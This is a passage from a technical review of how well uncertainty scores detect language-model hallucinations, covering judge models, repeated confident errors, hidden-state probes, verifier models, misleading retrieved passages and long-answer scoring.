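Unsupported additions are harder to detect than contradictions in all three models, and they are also more common in every model's answers. The differences in detection need careful interpretation because an answer that contains only an addition counts as free of error in the row for contradictions, and vice versa.

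The uncertainty scores rank fairly similarly whether they are used to detect contradictions or additions, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for Mistral-7B, 0.85 for Llama-2-13B and 0.61 for Llama-2-7B. A developer would therefore choose roughly the same scores for either purpose, at least when the model answers from supplied text. The choice of task seems to matter more than which of these two kinds of hallucination is being detected.

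The result changes when the evaluation measures how much of an answer is hallucinated. If quality is the share of tokens not marked as a contradiction or addition, and uncertainty scores are ranked by PRR, the rankings for contradictions and additions are negatively correlated in all three models (between −0.12 and −0.56). The correlation is positive again when the scores are ranked by their direct association with the hallucinated share. Because the result depends so much on the evaluation measure, it shouldn't guide the choice of score.

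### Judge models

RAGTruth is the only one of the four tasks with human labels. For the other three, Agnimo and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Bang and colleagues had used the much larger Llama 3.1 405B to verify LongWiki claims, and *Lost in Diffusion* used Gemini 2.5 Flash. So hallucination rates from these papers are not directly comparable, even when the task has the same name.

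Replacing the Llama judge with Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.906 for every combination of task and model. The main comparison therefore probably does not depend on the peculiarities of one judge.

The judges agreed less about the answers themselves. On PreciseWikiQA, the Qwen judge excluded 511 of Llama-2-7B's answers, while the Llama judge excluded only 233. On LongWiki, the two judges' quality scores had correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 for the Llama models but only 0.43 for Mistral-7B, and the judges gave the same verdict on only 72% of Mistral-7B's answers. Agnimo and colleagues say in their main text that the judges preserve the relative order of the answers, but this does not describe the Mistral-7B result well. Most uncertainty scores are close to chance on that part of the test, so even a stable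 ranking is weak evidence of which ones work.

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that either is right, since two language models can make the same mistakes. The compressed judge has not been checked against human verdicts.

### What the LongWiki and refusal labels measure

LongWiki combines the share of claims with support and the number of supported claims in one value. If an answer contains *m* claims and *s* of them have support, its precision is *s*/*m* and its recall is *s*/32, with a maximum of 1. The harmonic mean of the two is the answer's quality. With up to 32 supported claims, it simplifies to

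$$F_1@32 = \frac{2s}{m + 32}$$

An answer that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48 and so counts as hallucinated, while an answer with 32 supported claims and 32 unsupported ones scores 0.67 and does not.

This also distorts comparisons between models. A typical Llama-2-13B answer contains 19 claims, and 13 of them (68%) must be supported for the answer to reach 0.5. A typical Llama-2-7B answer contains 36 claims, and only 17 (47%) must be supported. The larger model has a higher average precision, 0.42 against 0.37, but 86% of its answers count as hallucinated, compared with 74% for the smaller model. Counting answers as hallucinated when their precision is below 0.5 would reverse the order, with 63% for the larger model and 75% for the smaller.

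Agnimo and colleagues found that using precision alone or recall alone gave similar rankings of the uncertainty scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. But two rankings can match even if all the AUROC values in one are higher. The weak results on LongWiki therefore show that the scores are poor at identifying answers with little supported content, but not how well they would identify unsupported claims.

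Every question in NonExistentRefusal is about something invented, so refusals are always labelled good and descriptions are always labelled bad. The test therefore compares the uncertainty of refusals with that of descriptions, which a reader can usually distinguish by reading the answer. A user would want to know whether a model is less certain when it describes an invented bookstore than when it describes a real one, but the test cannot show this because it contains no questions about real things.

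Refusals and descriptions also differ in ways unrelated to doubt. For Llama-2-13B, token count alone has an AUROC of 0.87, because its refusals are usually shorter than its descriptions. This is the same as AttentionScore and higher than claim-conditioned probability, at 0.85. Perplexity has an AUROC of only 0.25 for the same answers, so the model's refusals are usually less probable per token than its invented descriptions. A filter based on perplexity would therefore tend to remove honest refusals before invented descriptions.

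### New samples and stored answers

The human labels in RAGTruth apply to answers that the models wrote when Niu and colleagues built the collection. Scores based on token probabilities or attention describe these same answers, but semantic entropy and the graph scores measure the spread of ten new samples. Agnimo and colleagues don't report checking whether the new samples match the labeled answers.

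The labelled answer is also separate from the samples on the other tasks, but the same model, prompt and software produce both. For RAGTruth, the new samples could be unlike the stored answers if the model version, exact prompt or sampling settings differ.

The results for Mistral-7B give some reason to suspect this. Sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.76 for the stored answers but only 0.34 when averaged over the new samples. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, since dividing each value by the number of tokens still gives 0.56 for the stored answers and 0.34 for the samples. On the other three tasks, where Mistral-7B produced everything itself, the corresponding values differ by at most 0.05.

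This evidence is not proof, since Llama-2-13B shows a gap of 0.24 on NonExistentRefusal, where no stored answers are involved. That gap may arise because the model's samples mix refusals with descriptions. The evidence is still a reason to trust the RAGTruth results for sampling-based scores less than those for token probabilities. Having people label newly generated answers would resolve the question. Measuring how often the new samples agree with the stored answer would be an easier check.

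The chosen version of semantic entropy, which weights samples by their probability, may also do badly on long answers because the probabilities of long texts differ greatly. If two samples with different meanings have negative log-probabilities of 60 and 65, the first receives more than 99% of the weight, and the entropy is 0.04 instead of the 0.69 that equal weights would give. Long answers can therefore look certain even if all ten samples disagree. On LongWiki, the degree score based on contradictions avoids this weighting and reaches 0.65, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. But the weighting can't explain everything, because the degree score based on entailment doesn't use probabilities either, and its AUROC for Mistral-7B on RAGTruth is only 0.29.

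### Newer models

All three models date from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because RAGTruth has human labels only for a fixed set of answers, and they wanted to test the same models on every task. A partial update with a newer model is already possible, because *LUMINA* uses an extended RAGTruth test set in which other researchers annotated answers from Llama-3-8B.

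*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) tested newer models on part of the same data. It used Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to compute token probabilities for 875 stored answers from RAGTruth's question-answering task. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.61, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.62 respectively, or 0.58 on average. The average token probability did slightly better, at 0.63.

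These values are above chance, whereas perplexity averaged 0.44 in the study by Agnimo and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Ansari and Agrahari used only question answering, so differences between RAGTruth's three tasks could not affect their result. But none of the four models wrote the answers it scored, so perplexity here reflects the probability each model assigns to another model's text, not its uncertainty about its own. The answers also came from several models, and if the weaker ones wrote less predictable text and hallucinated more often, perplexity could partly reflect which model wrote an answer. The test therefore extends the finding of a weak link to newer scoring models, but not to hallucinations that newer models produce.

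## Why do models sometimes hallucinate with confidence?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia three times and gets "Sydney" each time. The capital is Canberra, but semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for three correct answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that most uncertainty scores in use have this weakness. The Sydney example comes from their conference slides.

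The uncertainty scores measure how well a model's outputs agree with one another. Training can teach a model a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. The outputs then agree equally well in both cases, so a wrong answer can receive a score that indicates high confidence.

### Clustering a model's own answers

Chen and colleagues compare uncertainty scores to clustering, which means sorting unlabelled data into groups. Semantic entropy and the graph scores group sampled answers, and the graph score based on eigenvalues estimates the number of groups. A clustering algorithm can show that its groups are compact and well separated, but not that they correspond to anything real, so ten samples of "Sydney" form a perfectly compact group even if the answer is wrong.

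The argument is weaker for P(True), which is measured by asking the model whether a finished answer is correct. Chen and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions, and found that answers with high and low P(True) lay in different regions. They conclude that P(True) is also a form of clustering. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so almost any theory would predict that the states differ between high and low values.

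Chen and colleagues' data also suggest that the scores don't all measure the same thing. For each score, they listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty, then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The lists for semantic entropy and P(True) had a similarity of 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score reached only 0.13, even though both group sampled answers. Chen and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the scores are unreliable, but it also counts against their claim that the scores are "philosophically identical".

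The argument excludes three types of method: token entropy and perplexity, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels. The first two can still miss confident errors. If a model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, token entropy is low, and an ensemble whose members all learned the same falsehood will agree on it. Only the classifiers use outside information about which answers are right.

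Chen and colleagues also raise and answer five objections. The most serious is that an uncertainty estimate should measure what a model believes, not whether the belief is true. If a model learned a falsehood from biased data, an accurate estimate should show high confidence, and the model is at fault. They accept the distinction in theory but reply that a safeguard is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge uncertainty scores by this standard whenever they compute an AUROC against correctness. The objection and the reply are compatible, since a score can measure a model's belief perfectly and still detect hallucinations poorly.

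Another objection is that many open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, have no single correct answer, so agreement is the only practical signal. Chen and colleagues reply that a legal argument can take many forms, but each case it cites either exists or doesn't. The remaining objections are that agreement is a good enough proxy for correctness, that a score's sensitivity to its settings is useful, and that larger models will solve the problem. Experiments on repeated errors provide some evidence on all three.

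### Four causes of hallucination

In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to four causes: false knowledge in the model, missing knowledge or weak reasoning, too much randomness in generation, and a lack of faithfulness. They expect only false knowledge to leave uncertainty low in most cases, and think uncertainty scores can often detect hallucinations from the other three causes.

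The evidence comes from individual examples, with no measurement of how often each cause raises uncertainty. When asked where in the body the sphenoid bone is, Llama-2-7B wrongly answered "brain", and its other samples included "head" and the correct "skull". The samples disagree, as expected when a model hallucinates. In another example, Mistral-7B was asked whom Frick removed from the police force. The reference answer is anyone he suspected of being a Republican, but the model answered "the corrupt" in every sample.

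Nothing shows that Mistral-7B had learned this as a fact. "The corrupt" is an obvious guess from the wording of the question, and a model that lacks the answer may make the same guess every time, like the model that always falls back on 1 January. Missing knowledge can therefore produce confident errors too. The claim about faithfulness is also doubtful, because semantic entropy did worse than chance on RAGTruth.

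### Repeated errors and model size

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as repeated if an NLI model classified all 16 answers as having the same meaning.

Whether an error is labelled "repeated" depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. At temperature 1, all 15 samples are wrong only 4% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94 and all 15 samples are wrong 40% of the time. Some "repeated" errors therefore occur even though the model's probabilities show some doubt.

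Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, counting errors that varied between samples separately from errors that repeated. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them were repeated.

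Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using SciQ and TriviaQA. They trained the probes on the models' hidden states. One test compared right answers with repeated errors, and the other compared right answers with varying errors. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the models and question sets.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
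|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. If all samples agree, the entropy is zero, so no right answer can score lower and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 unless the score and the label use different samples. Individual results ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The results for token probability, P(True) and hidden states are more informative, because Tan and colleagues didn't use them to select the errors. All of these detectors also did worse on repeated errors.

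An overall AUROC can hide this difference because it averages over all errors. If a model makes 300 varying errors and 100 repeated ones, the table's values for semantic entropy give an overall AUROC of 0.78. If a larger model makes only 100 of each, and the score works as well as before on each type, the overall AUROC falls to 0.67 even though the model has improved. This supports Chen and colleagues' reply that easy cases dominate the average and that agreement is a poor proxy for correctness where errors are most stable. It also gives less reason to hope that larger models alone will solve the problem.

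The evidence on settings is more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested semantic entropy with Mistral-7B and found average AUROCs of 0.67 at temperature 0.1, 0.76 at 0.5, 0.77 at 1 and 0.64 at 2. At a very low temperature the model repeats most of its errors, and at a very high one its right answers vary too. Between 0.5 and 1, the range most studies use, temperature made little difference on average. Chen and colleagues describe a "crisis" of sensitivity, which seems too strong for temperature at least.

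Tan and colleagues suggest that models may repeat errors because of common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not establish the cause.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models also make confident errors on questions that they otherwise answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) looked for such cases and excluded errors in which the model had never learned the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025), by an overlapping group, extended the work with more natural prompts.

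*HACK* tests whether a model knows the answer to a question by giving it a prompt with three worked examples and collecting six answers, one greedy and five sampled at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six match the reference exactly, and as not knowing it if none do. Few questions fall in between. For example, Mistral-7B was right all six times on 65% of the TriviaQA questions and never right on 32%. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the figures were 31% and 64%.

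The researchers then asked the known questions again using different prompts, each with only one worked example. Some prompts told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and others were ordinary requests for help. Another contained spelling mistakes and described a weak student taking a hard test. Three models now gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

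A model that answers a question correctly six times under one prompt may not have stored the fact in a form it can use under others. To test this, Simhi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering, which means changing the model's internal activity while it answers. They took the average activity for right answers, subtracted the average for wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference in 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The gap supports their distinction between known and unknown questions. However, steering didn't correct most errors, and a model that has just answered a question correctly six times may need only a small disturbance of any kind to return to the right answer.

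An error also has to be confident to count. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that minimised the number of mistakes, counting wrong answers above it and right answers below it:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \bigl[N_{\text{wrong}}(c > t) + N_{\text{right}}(c < t)\bigr]$$

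Here *c* is the certainty of an answer, and each *N* is the number of wrong or right answers that meet the condition in brackets. The researchers used equal numbers of wrong and right answers. Right answers were far more common, so keeping the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as confident.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions lie above the threshold. *HACK* reports 9% to 43% across models, certainty measures and question sets. The table shows *HACK*'s results for Mistral-7B with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

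| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 18% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18% | 42% | 22% | 27% |
| Semantic entropy | 11% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

These shares cover only errors on known questions. For the base version and the ordinary prompts, errors that are confident by first-token probability make up roughly 0.6% of all questions in TriviaQA and 1.1% in Natural Questions. The model surely makes other confident errors on questions it never answers correctly, but neither study counts them.

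Instruction-tuned models still make confident errors, and their raw certainty values are higher than those of base models. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had one of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated, but their table gives mixed support. They set a new certainty threshold for each model, and the share of errors above it was higher after tuning in four comparisons and lower in two. Confident errors also persist in a larger model, with Gemma-2-27B about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

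With an imperfect certainty score, some errors will always fall above the threshold, so confident errors might be noise. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under different prompts. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, with first-token probability as the measure, the sets of confident errors had an average Jaccard similarity of 41%, compared with 14% for random selections of errors of the same size. This rules out pure chance, but it doesn't show that confident errors have a distinct cause, since a model's certainty about a question may carry over from one prompt to the next.

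### Rephrasing the question

All these errors on known questions are recoverable, because the model gave the right answer under another prompt. Repeated errors may be recoverable too, since Tan and colleagues sampled answers to only one wording of each question. Kim and colleagues tested how many wrong answers persist when the wording changes.

One study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions. Each question had 30 paraphrases, which were combined with several instructions and five decoding settings. When the original answer was wrong, the error counted as recoverable if the model answered correctly under any other condition. If it never did, the question counted as expressed uncertainty if the model expressed doubt under any condition, and as a persistent error otherwise.

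About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. More paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit on the true share. Kim and colleagues also checked that the paraphrases contained no hints about the answer.

A model may not know the answer even when its error is recoverable. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly for only 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama for 13%. A model making independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, has a 79% chance of at least one right answer in 30 attempts. The recoverable label therefore shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it can tell which answer is right.

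Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, seven of which use uncertainty to detect them. They labelled the questions twice, first with instructions that asked only for an answer, and then with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The table shows averages for the seven uncertainty-based detectors. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of hallucination.

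| | Persistent errors | Recoverable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of labels | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Mean score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed by the detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **"I don't know" allowed** | | | |
| Share of labels | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by the detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

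The detectors received only the original question in both cases, so the second half of the table seems to show mostly new labels for the same answers. Consistent with this, the combined miss rate for persistent errors and expressed uncertainty is about 34% in the first half and 33% in the second. The additional instruction splits this group into errors where the model would admit ignorance if invited to, of which the detectors miss about three in ten, and errors where it would still answer, of which they miss half.

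Kim and colleagues do not count an admission of doubt as a hallucination, so they regard the high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure. But a question gets the expressed uncertainty label if the model admits doubt under any condition. Its answer to the original question may have been a plain false statement, which a user would want to be warned about.

The 50.4% figure is also uncertain because it covers only 4% of the labels and miss rates varied widely across the seven detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. The miss rates don't show how often the detectors flagged correct answers, and a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

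When "I don't know" wasn't an option, uncertainty-based detectors found persistent errors about as often as recoverable ones, and even gave them higher scores. An error that survives every rephrasing isn't necessarily a confident one, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time. But persistent errors are much harder to correct. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

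### Signals inside the model

Agreement between answers cannot reveal an error that the model always repeats, so it makes sense to examine the model's hidden states. Kim and colleagues found that methods using internal signals detected these persistent errors better than methods using stated confidence or agreement between samples. They also found that persistent errors were more common than recoverable ones. But they compared only four internal methods with three agreement methods and two stated-confidence methods, and two of the methods belong to two groups each. The difference in detection may depend as much on the particular methods as on the type of signal.

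*HACK* provides similar evidence. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on hidden states and had the model decline to answer when a probe predicted an error. On questions whose answers the model knew, this prevented more confident errors than uncertainty scores or prompts that asked the model to reflect. The uncertainty scores were at a disadvantage because the researchers had selected these errors for their high certainty. A probe trained on errors from one type of prompt also worked almost as well on the others, which is stronger evidence than that comparison. Raising the share of confident errors in the training data to 65% improved the results further, but the model still made many of these errors.

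Internal signals do not help much if they measure only how far the samples differ. The effective rank that Wang and colleagues propose uses the hidden states of ten sampled answers, which form the columns of a matrix. They compute the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which show how strongly the columns extend in different directions, and then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

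The effective rank is roughly the number of distinct directions among the answers. It ranges from 1, if all the states are identical, to 10, if they are all equally long and at right angles to each other. For the repeated answer "the corrupt", the ten states were identical, so the effective rank was 1. In tests with three models on four sets of questions, the average AUROC was 0.77, less than 0.01 higher than for semantic entropy.

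Wang and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations from a single answer by measuring how much its hidden state changed from layer to layer, but the AUROC was only about 0.57. They suggest that the randomness of generation masks, within a single answer, the effect of missing knowledge, but they call their mathematical argument for this heuristic.

The probes trained by Tan and colleagues and by Simhi and colleagues do better, probably because they learn from labelled right and wrong answers. But they may detect how readily the model recalls something rather than whether it is true. If so, they would catch many guesses but accept a falsehood that the model had learned well. AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.81 for repeated errors and from 0.89 to 0.75 for probes tested on a different set of questions. Both drops fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody knows which of these errors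 came from learned falsehoods. A clearer test would be to add false statements to the model's training data and check whether a probe can distinguish them from facts the model learned equally well.

### Checking with a second model

Tan and colleagues improved detection by giving the question and answer to another model, the verifier. They trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states and combined its score with the original probe's. This raised the average AUROC for repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other question set.

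For the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, they compared four verifiers:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined with the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The original model's own probe reached 0.83. Two models less than half the original model's size detected its errors almost as well, even though their hidden states contain no direct trace of its uncertainty when it wrote the answer. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best combination did not use the original model at all. Much of what a probe detects in these tests therefore seems to concern the answer itself rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

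A second model can help only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and would probably have avoided many of the errors anyway. *HACK* compares models of similar size on questions that both can answer. The sets of questions they got wrong had Jaccard similarities of 0.09 to 0.16, so most errors were specific to one model. The overlap was still greater than chance, since the similarity would be about 0.05 if two models each made errors independently on 10% of the questions. When two models have learned the same falsehood, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

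## What changes with supplied documents and long answers?

A model can also pick up a falsehood from the text in its prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model passages to answer from. These passages usually lower the model's uncertainty, whether or not its answer is right.

Suppose a passage wrongly names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium. A model that copies the passage answers "Wembley" in every sample, so semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if every sample gave the correct answer, "Old Trafford". An irrelevant passage can have the same effect if the model keeps picking the same name from it. The Wembley answer is false, but it isn't a hallucination in the sense used here, because the text the model was supposed to rely on supports it.

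Facts a model learned in training cause the opposite problem. If a model summarises an article about Albert Einstein and adds his date of birth, which the article doesn't mention, the addition is true but unsupported. Because the model has learned the date well, it gives the date a high probability and repeats it across samples. The better a model has learned a fact, the harder it is to detect with an uncertainty score that the fact is missing from the text. This may partly explain why semantic entropy did worse than chance on RAGTruth, where most hallucinations were unsupported additions.

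### Misleading passages

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) gives an example with Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who the US president was, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained. When the prompt included a claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model gave that name instead, with more confidence. The paper lists five candidate first tokens with their logits, the raw values from which a model computes probabilities. Among these five, the top token's probability rises from 98% without the claim to over 99.99% with it. When the prompt only told the model to think about who had won, the top token's probability was 87%, and that token began a more cautious reply.

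Zhou and colleagues measure uncertainty from the logits directly. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the *K* highest logits at a position, the score is

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

For the five listed tokens, this gives 0.045 without context, 0.033 with the false claim and 0.051 with the neutral prompt. The score depends on the size of the logits, not just the differences between them. Adding 10 to every logit would lower the score without changing any probabilities, so the score can change for reasons that don't affect what the model writes.

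For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Fanar-1-9B then answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one.

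The passages strongly affected accuracy. With correct passages, the share of right answers was close to 100% for most questions. With misleading passages, the shares were concentrated near zero, and without a passage they were more spread out. Zhou and colleagues plot these results as distributions instead of averages.

The analysis of confidence used questions whose answers changed once a passage was supplied. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60% of its 15 answers were right, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. When a correct passage moved a question from mostly wrong to mostly right, uncertainty fell, as it should. But when a misleading passage did the reverse, uncertainty also shifted towards lower values and its distribution narrowed, most of all for Gemma.

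This is good evidence that misleading text can produce confident errors, but it doesn't show how often. The selection leaves out questions that the model answered correctly despite the false passage, and those on which it got about half of its answers right. Some of these may have had high uncertainty. The plots also show the average of the lowest token scores in each answer, and an answer can contain several very certain tokens but still have high uncertainty at the name that matters.

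Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states to detect wrong answers. On TriviaQA, their probe that averages several tokens had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three models, hardly better than the 0.77 to 0.81 for average log-probability. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the probe did much better than log-probability, with 0.73 to 0.76 compared with 0.55 to 0.60. Neither question set contains the rewritten passages, so the results don't establish that probes can detect errors copied from a misleading document.

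### Five conditions for a score

Even accurate documents can distort uncertainty scores. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five conditions a score should meet when a model receives a document, assuming the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. Each condition compares the model's answer to a question before and after it receives the document.

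They tested seven scores, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B on 3,000 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA. The scores were the average negative log-probability of ten samples, semantic entropy, versions of both that give more weight to important tokens, and three graph scores. The table shows one of the graph scores, the degree score, for Llama on PopQA. The first four rows use documents from a standard search model called Contriever, and the last uses deliberately irrelevant documents.

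| Answer without and with the document | Relation to the document | Uncertainty should | Average degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Document supports it | Fall | 0.230 → 0.043 |
| Same answer | Document contradicts it | Rise | 0.228 → 0.073 |
| Wrong, then right | Document supports the new answer | Fall | 0.588 → 0.035 |
| Right, then wrong | Document contradicts the new answer | Rise | 0.320 → 0.115 |
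| Same answer | Document is unrelated | Stay about the same | 0.256 → 0.309 |

All seven scores fell on average in the first four cases, so they met the two conditions that require a fall and violated the two that require a rise. Soudani and colleagues found that, for Llama, only the two weighted scores even partly met the condition for unrelated documents, while for Mistral all seven met it on PopQA but not on the other question sets. They count any statistically significant change as a violation. By that rule, the rise in the degree score from 0.256 to 0.309 is acceptable, but the rise in average negative log-probability from 0.897 to 0.909 is not.

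Results for individual questions varied a good deal around the averages. When the answer changed from right to wrong, uncertainty rose for 18% to 67% of questions, depending on the score and the question set.

Irrelevant documents made Mistral's answers look as certain as relevant ones did. The eigenvalue score, a soft count of the different meanings among ten samples, fell from 4.2 without a document to 1.1 with either kind. For Llama, average semantic entropy also fell with irrelevant documents. It rose slightly when the answer stayed the same, so the overall fall must come from questions where the irrelevant text changed the answer.

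The conditions have weaknesses as a standard. Soudani and colleagues derive the two conditions about changed answers by assuming that wrong answers are always more uncertain than right ones, which is the link in question. Their main test also assumes that the document contradicts any wrong answer, though the document may not contain the right one. A second test with an NLI model led to similar conclusions. The main test also requires exact matches, so "Old Trafford stadium" would count as a different answer from "Old Trafford", and as an error if "Old Trafford" is the listed answer.

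A score can violate the conditions and still help to detect errors. In the table, the wrong answers in the second and fourth rows have average scores of 0.073 and 0.115 after retrieval, compared with 0.043 and 0.035 for right answers. With Contriever's documents, the AUROCs that Soudani and colleagues give for four scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.73. But scores are lower after retrieval, so a developer who had chosen a threshold of 0.2 for flagging answers from memory would miss most of these errors once the system started to use documents.

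Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction. It multiplies an uncertainty score *U* by a factor that depends on the document:

$$U_{\text{cal}} = \bigl(1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2\bigr)\,U$$

Here *E* measures how well the old answer, given without the document, agrees with the new answer, given with it. $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well the document supports the old and the new answer. The factor is 0.2 if all three are 1 and 1.2 if all three are 0. With MiniCheck, a model trained to check sentences against a text, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on NQ-Open, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

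Soudani and colleagues attribute the gain to the corrected scores meeting more of the conditions. But on NQ-Open, the correction raised the AUROC of average negative log-probability from 0.65 to 0.70, even though the share of cases in which the score rose for a contradicted answer fell from 48% to 37%. A simpler explanation is that the large weight on $R_2$ makes the score mostly a check of the answer against the document. If the document is wrong, the same factor makes an error copied from it look safer. Multiplying by a factor also cannot raise a score of zero, which is the degree score when all samples agree.

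*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* checks the entities in an answer against retrieved evidence. The stated reason is that uncertainty and self-consistency depend on what a model learned in training, which may be outdated or incomplete.

### One score for a long answer

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported statements, so a single uncertainty score can hide an error even if the model was clearly unsure about it. Suppose a biography makes ten claims. Nine are supported and score 0.1 each, and the tenth, a false date of birth, scores 0.9, so the average is 0.18. Another biography makes ten supported claims in less common wording, each scoring 0.2, so its average is 0.20. The biography with the false date looks safer, although that date has the highest score of all 20 claims.

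Using the highest claim score would solve the problem in this example, because the first biography would score 0.9 and the second 0.2. But the highest score becomes less reliable as answers get longer. If each supported claim has an independent 5% chance of a very high score, a fully supported biography with 10 claims has a 40% chance of a false alarm, and one with 50 claims has a 92% chance.

Semantic entropy has a different problem with whole biographies. Ten biographies of the same person will rarely contain exactly the same details, so each usually forms its own group. Equal-weight semantic entropy is then at its maximum whether the date of birth is right or wrong.

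Scores for individual tokens can locate a doubtful word, but they mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography that correctly lists three films in which the actress Taral Hicks appeared. The films could come in any order. If the model gave each a 1/3 probability of coming first, the token entropy at that point would be 1.10 nats. The entropy would be the same if the model were choosing between three equally likely dates of birth, even though at most one of those dates could be correct.

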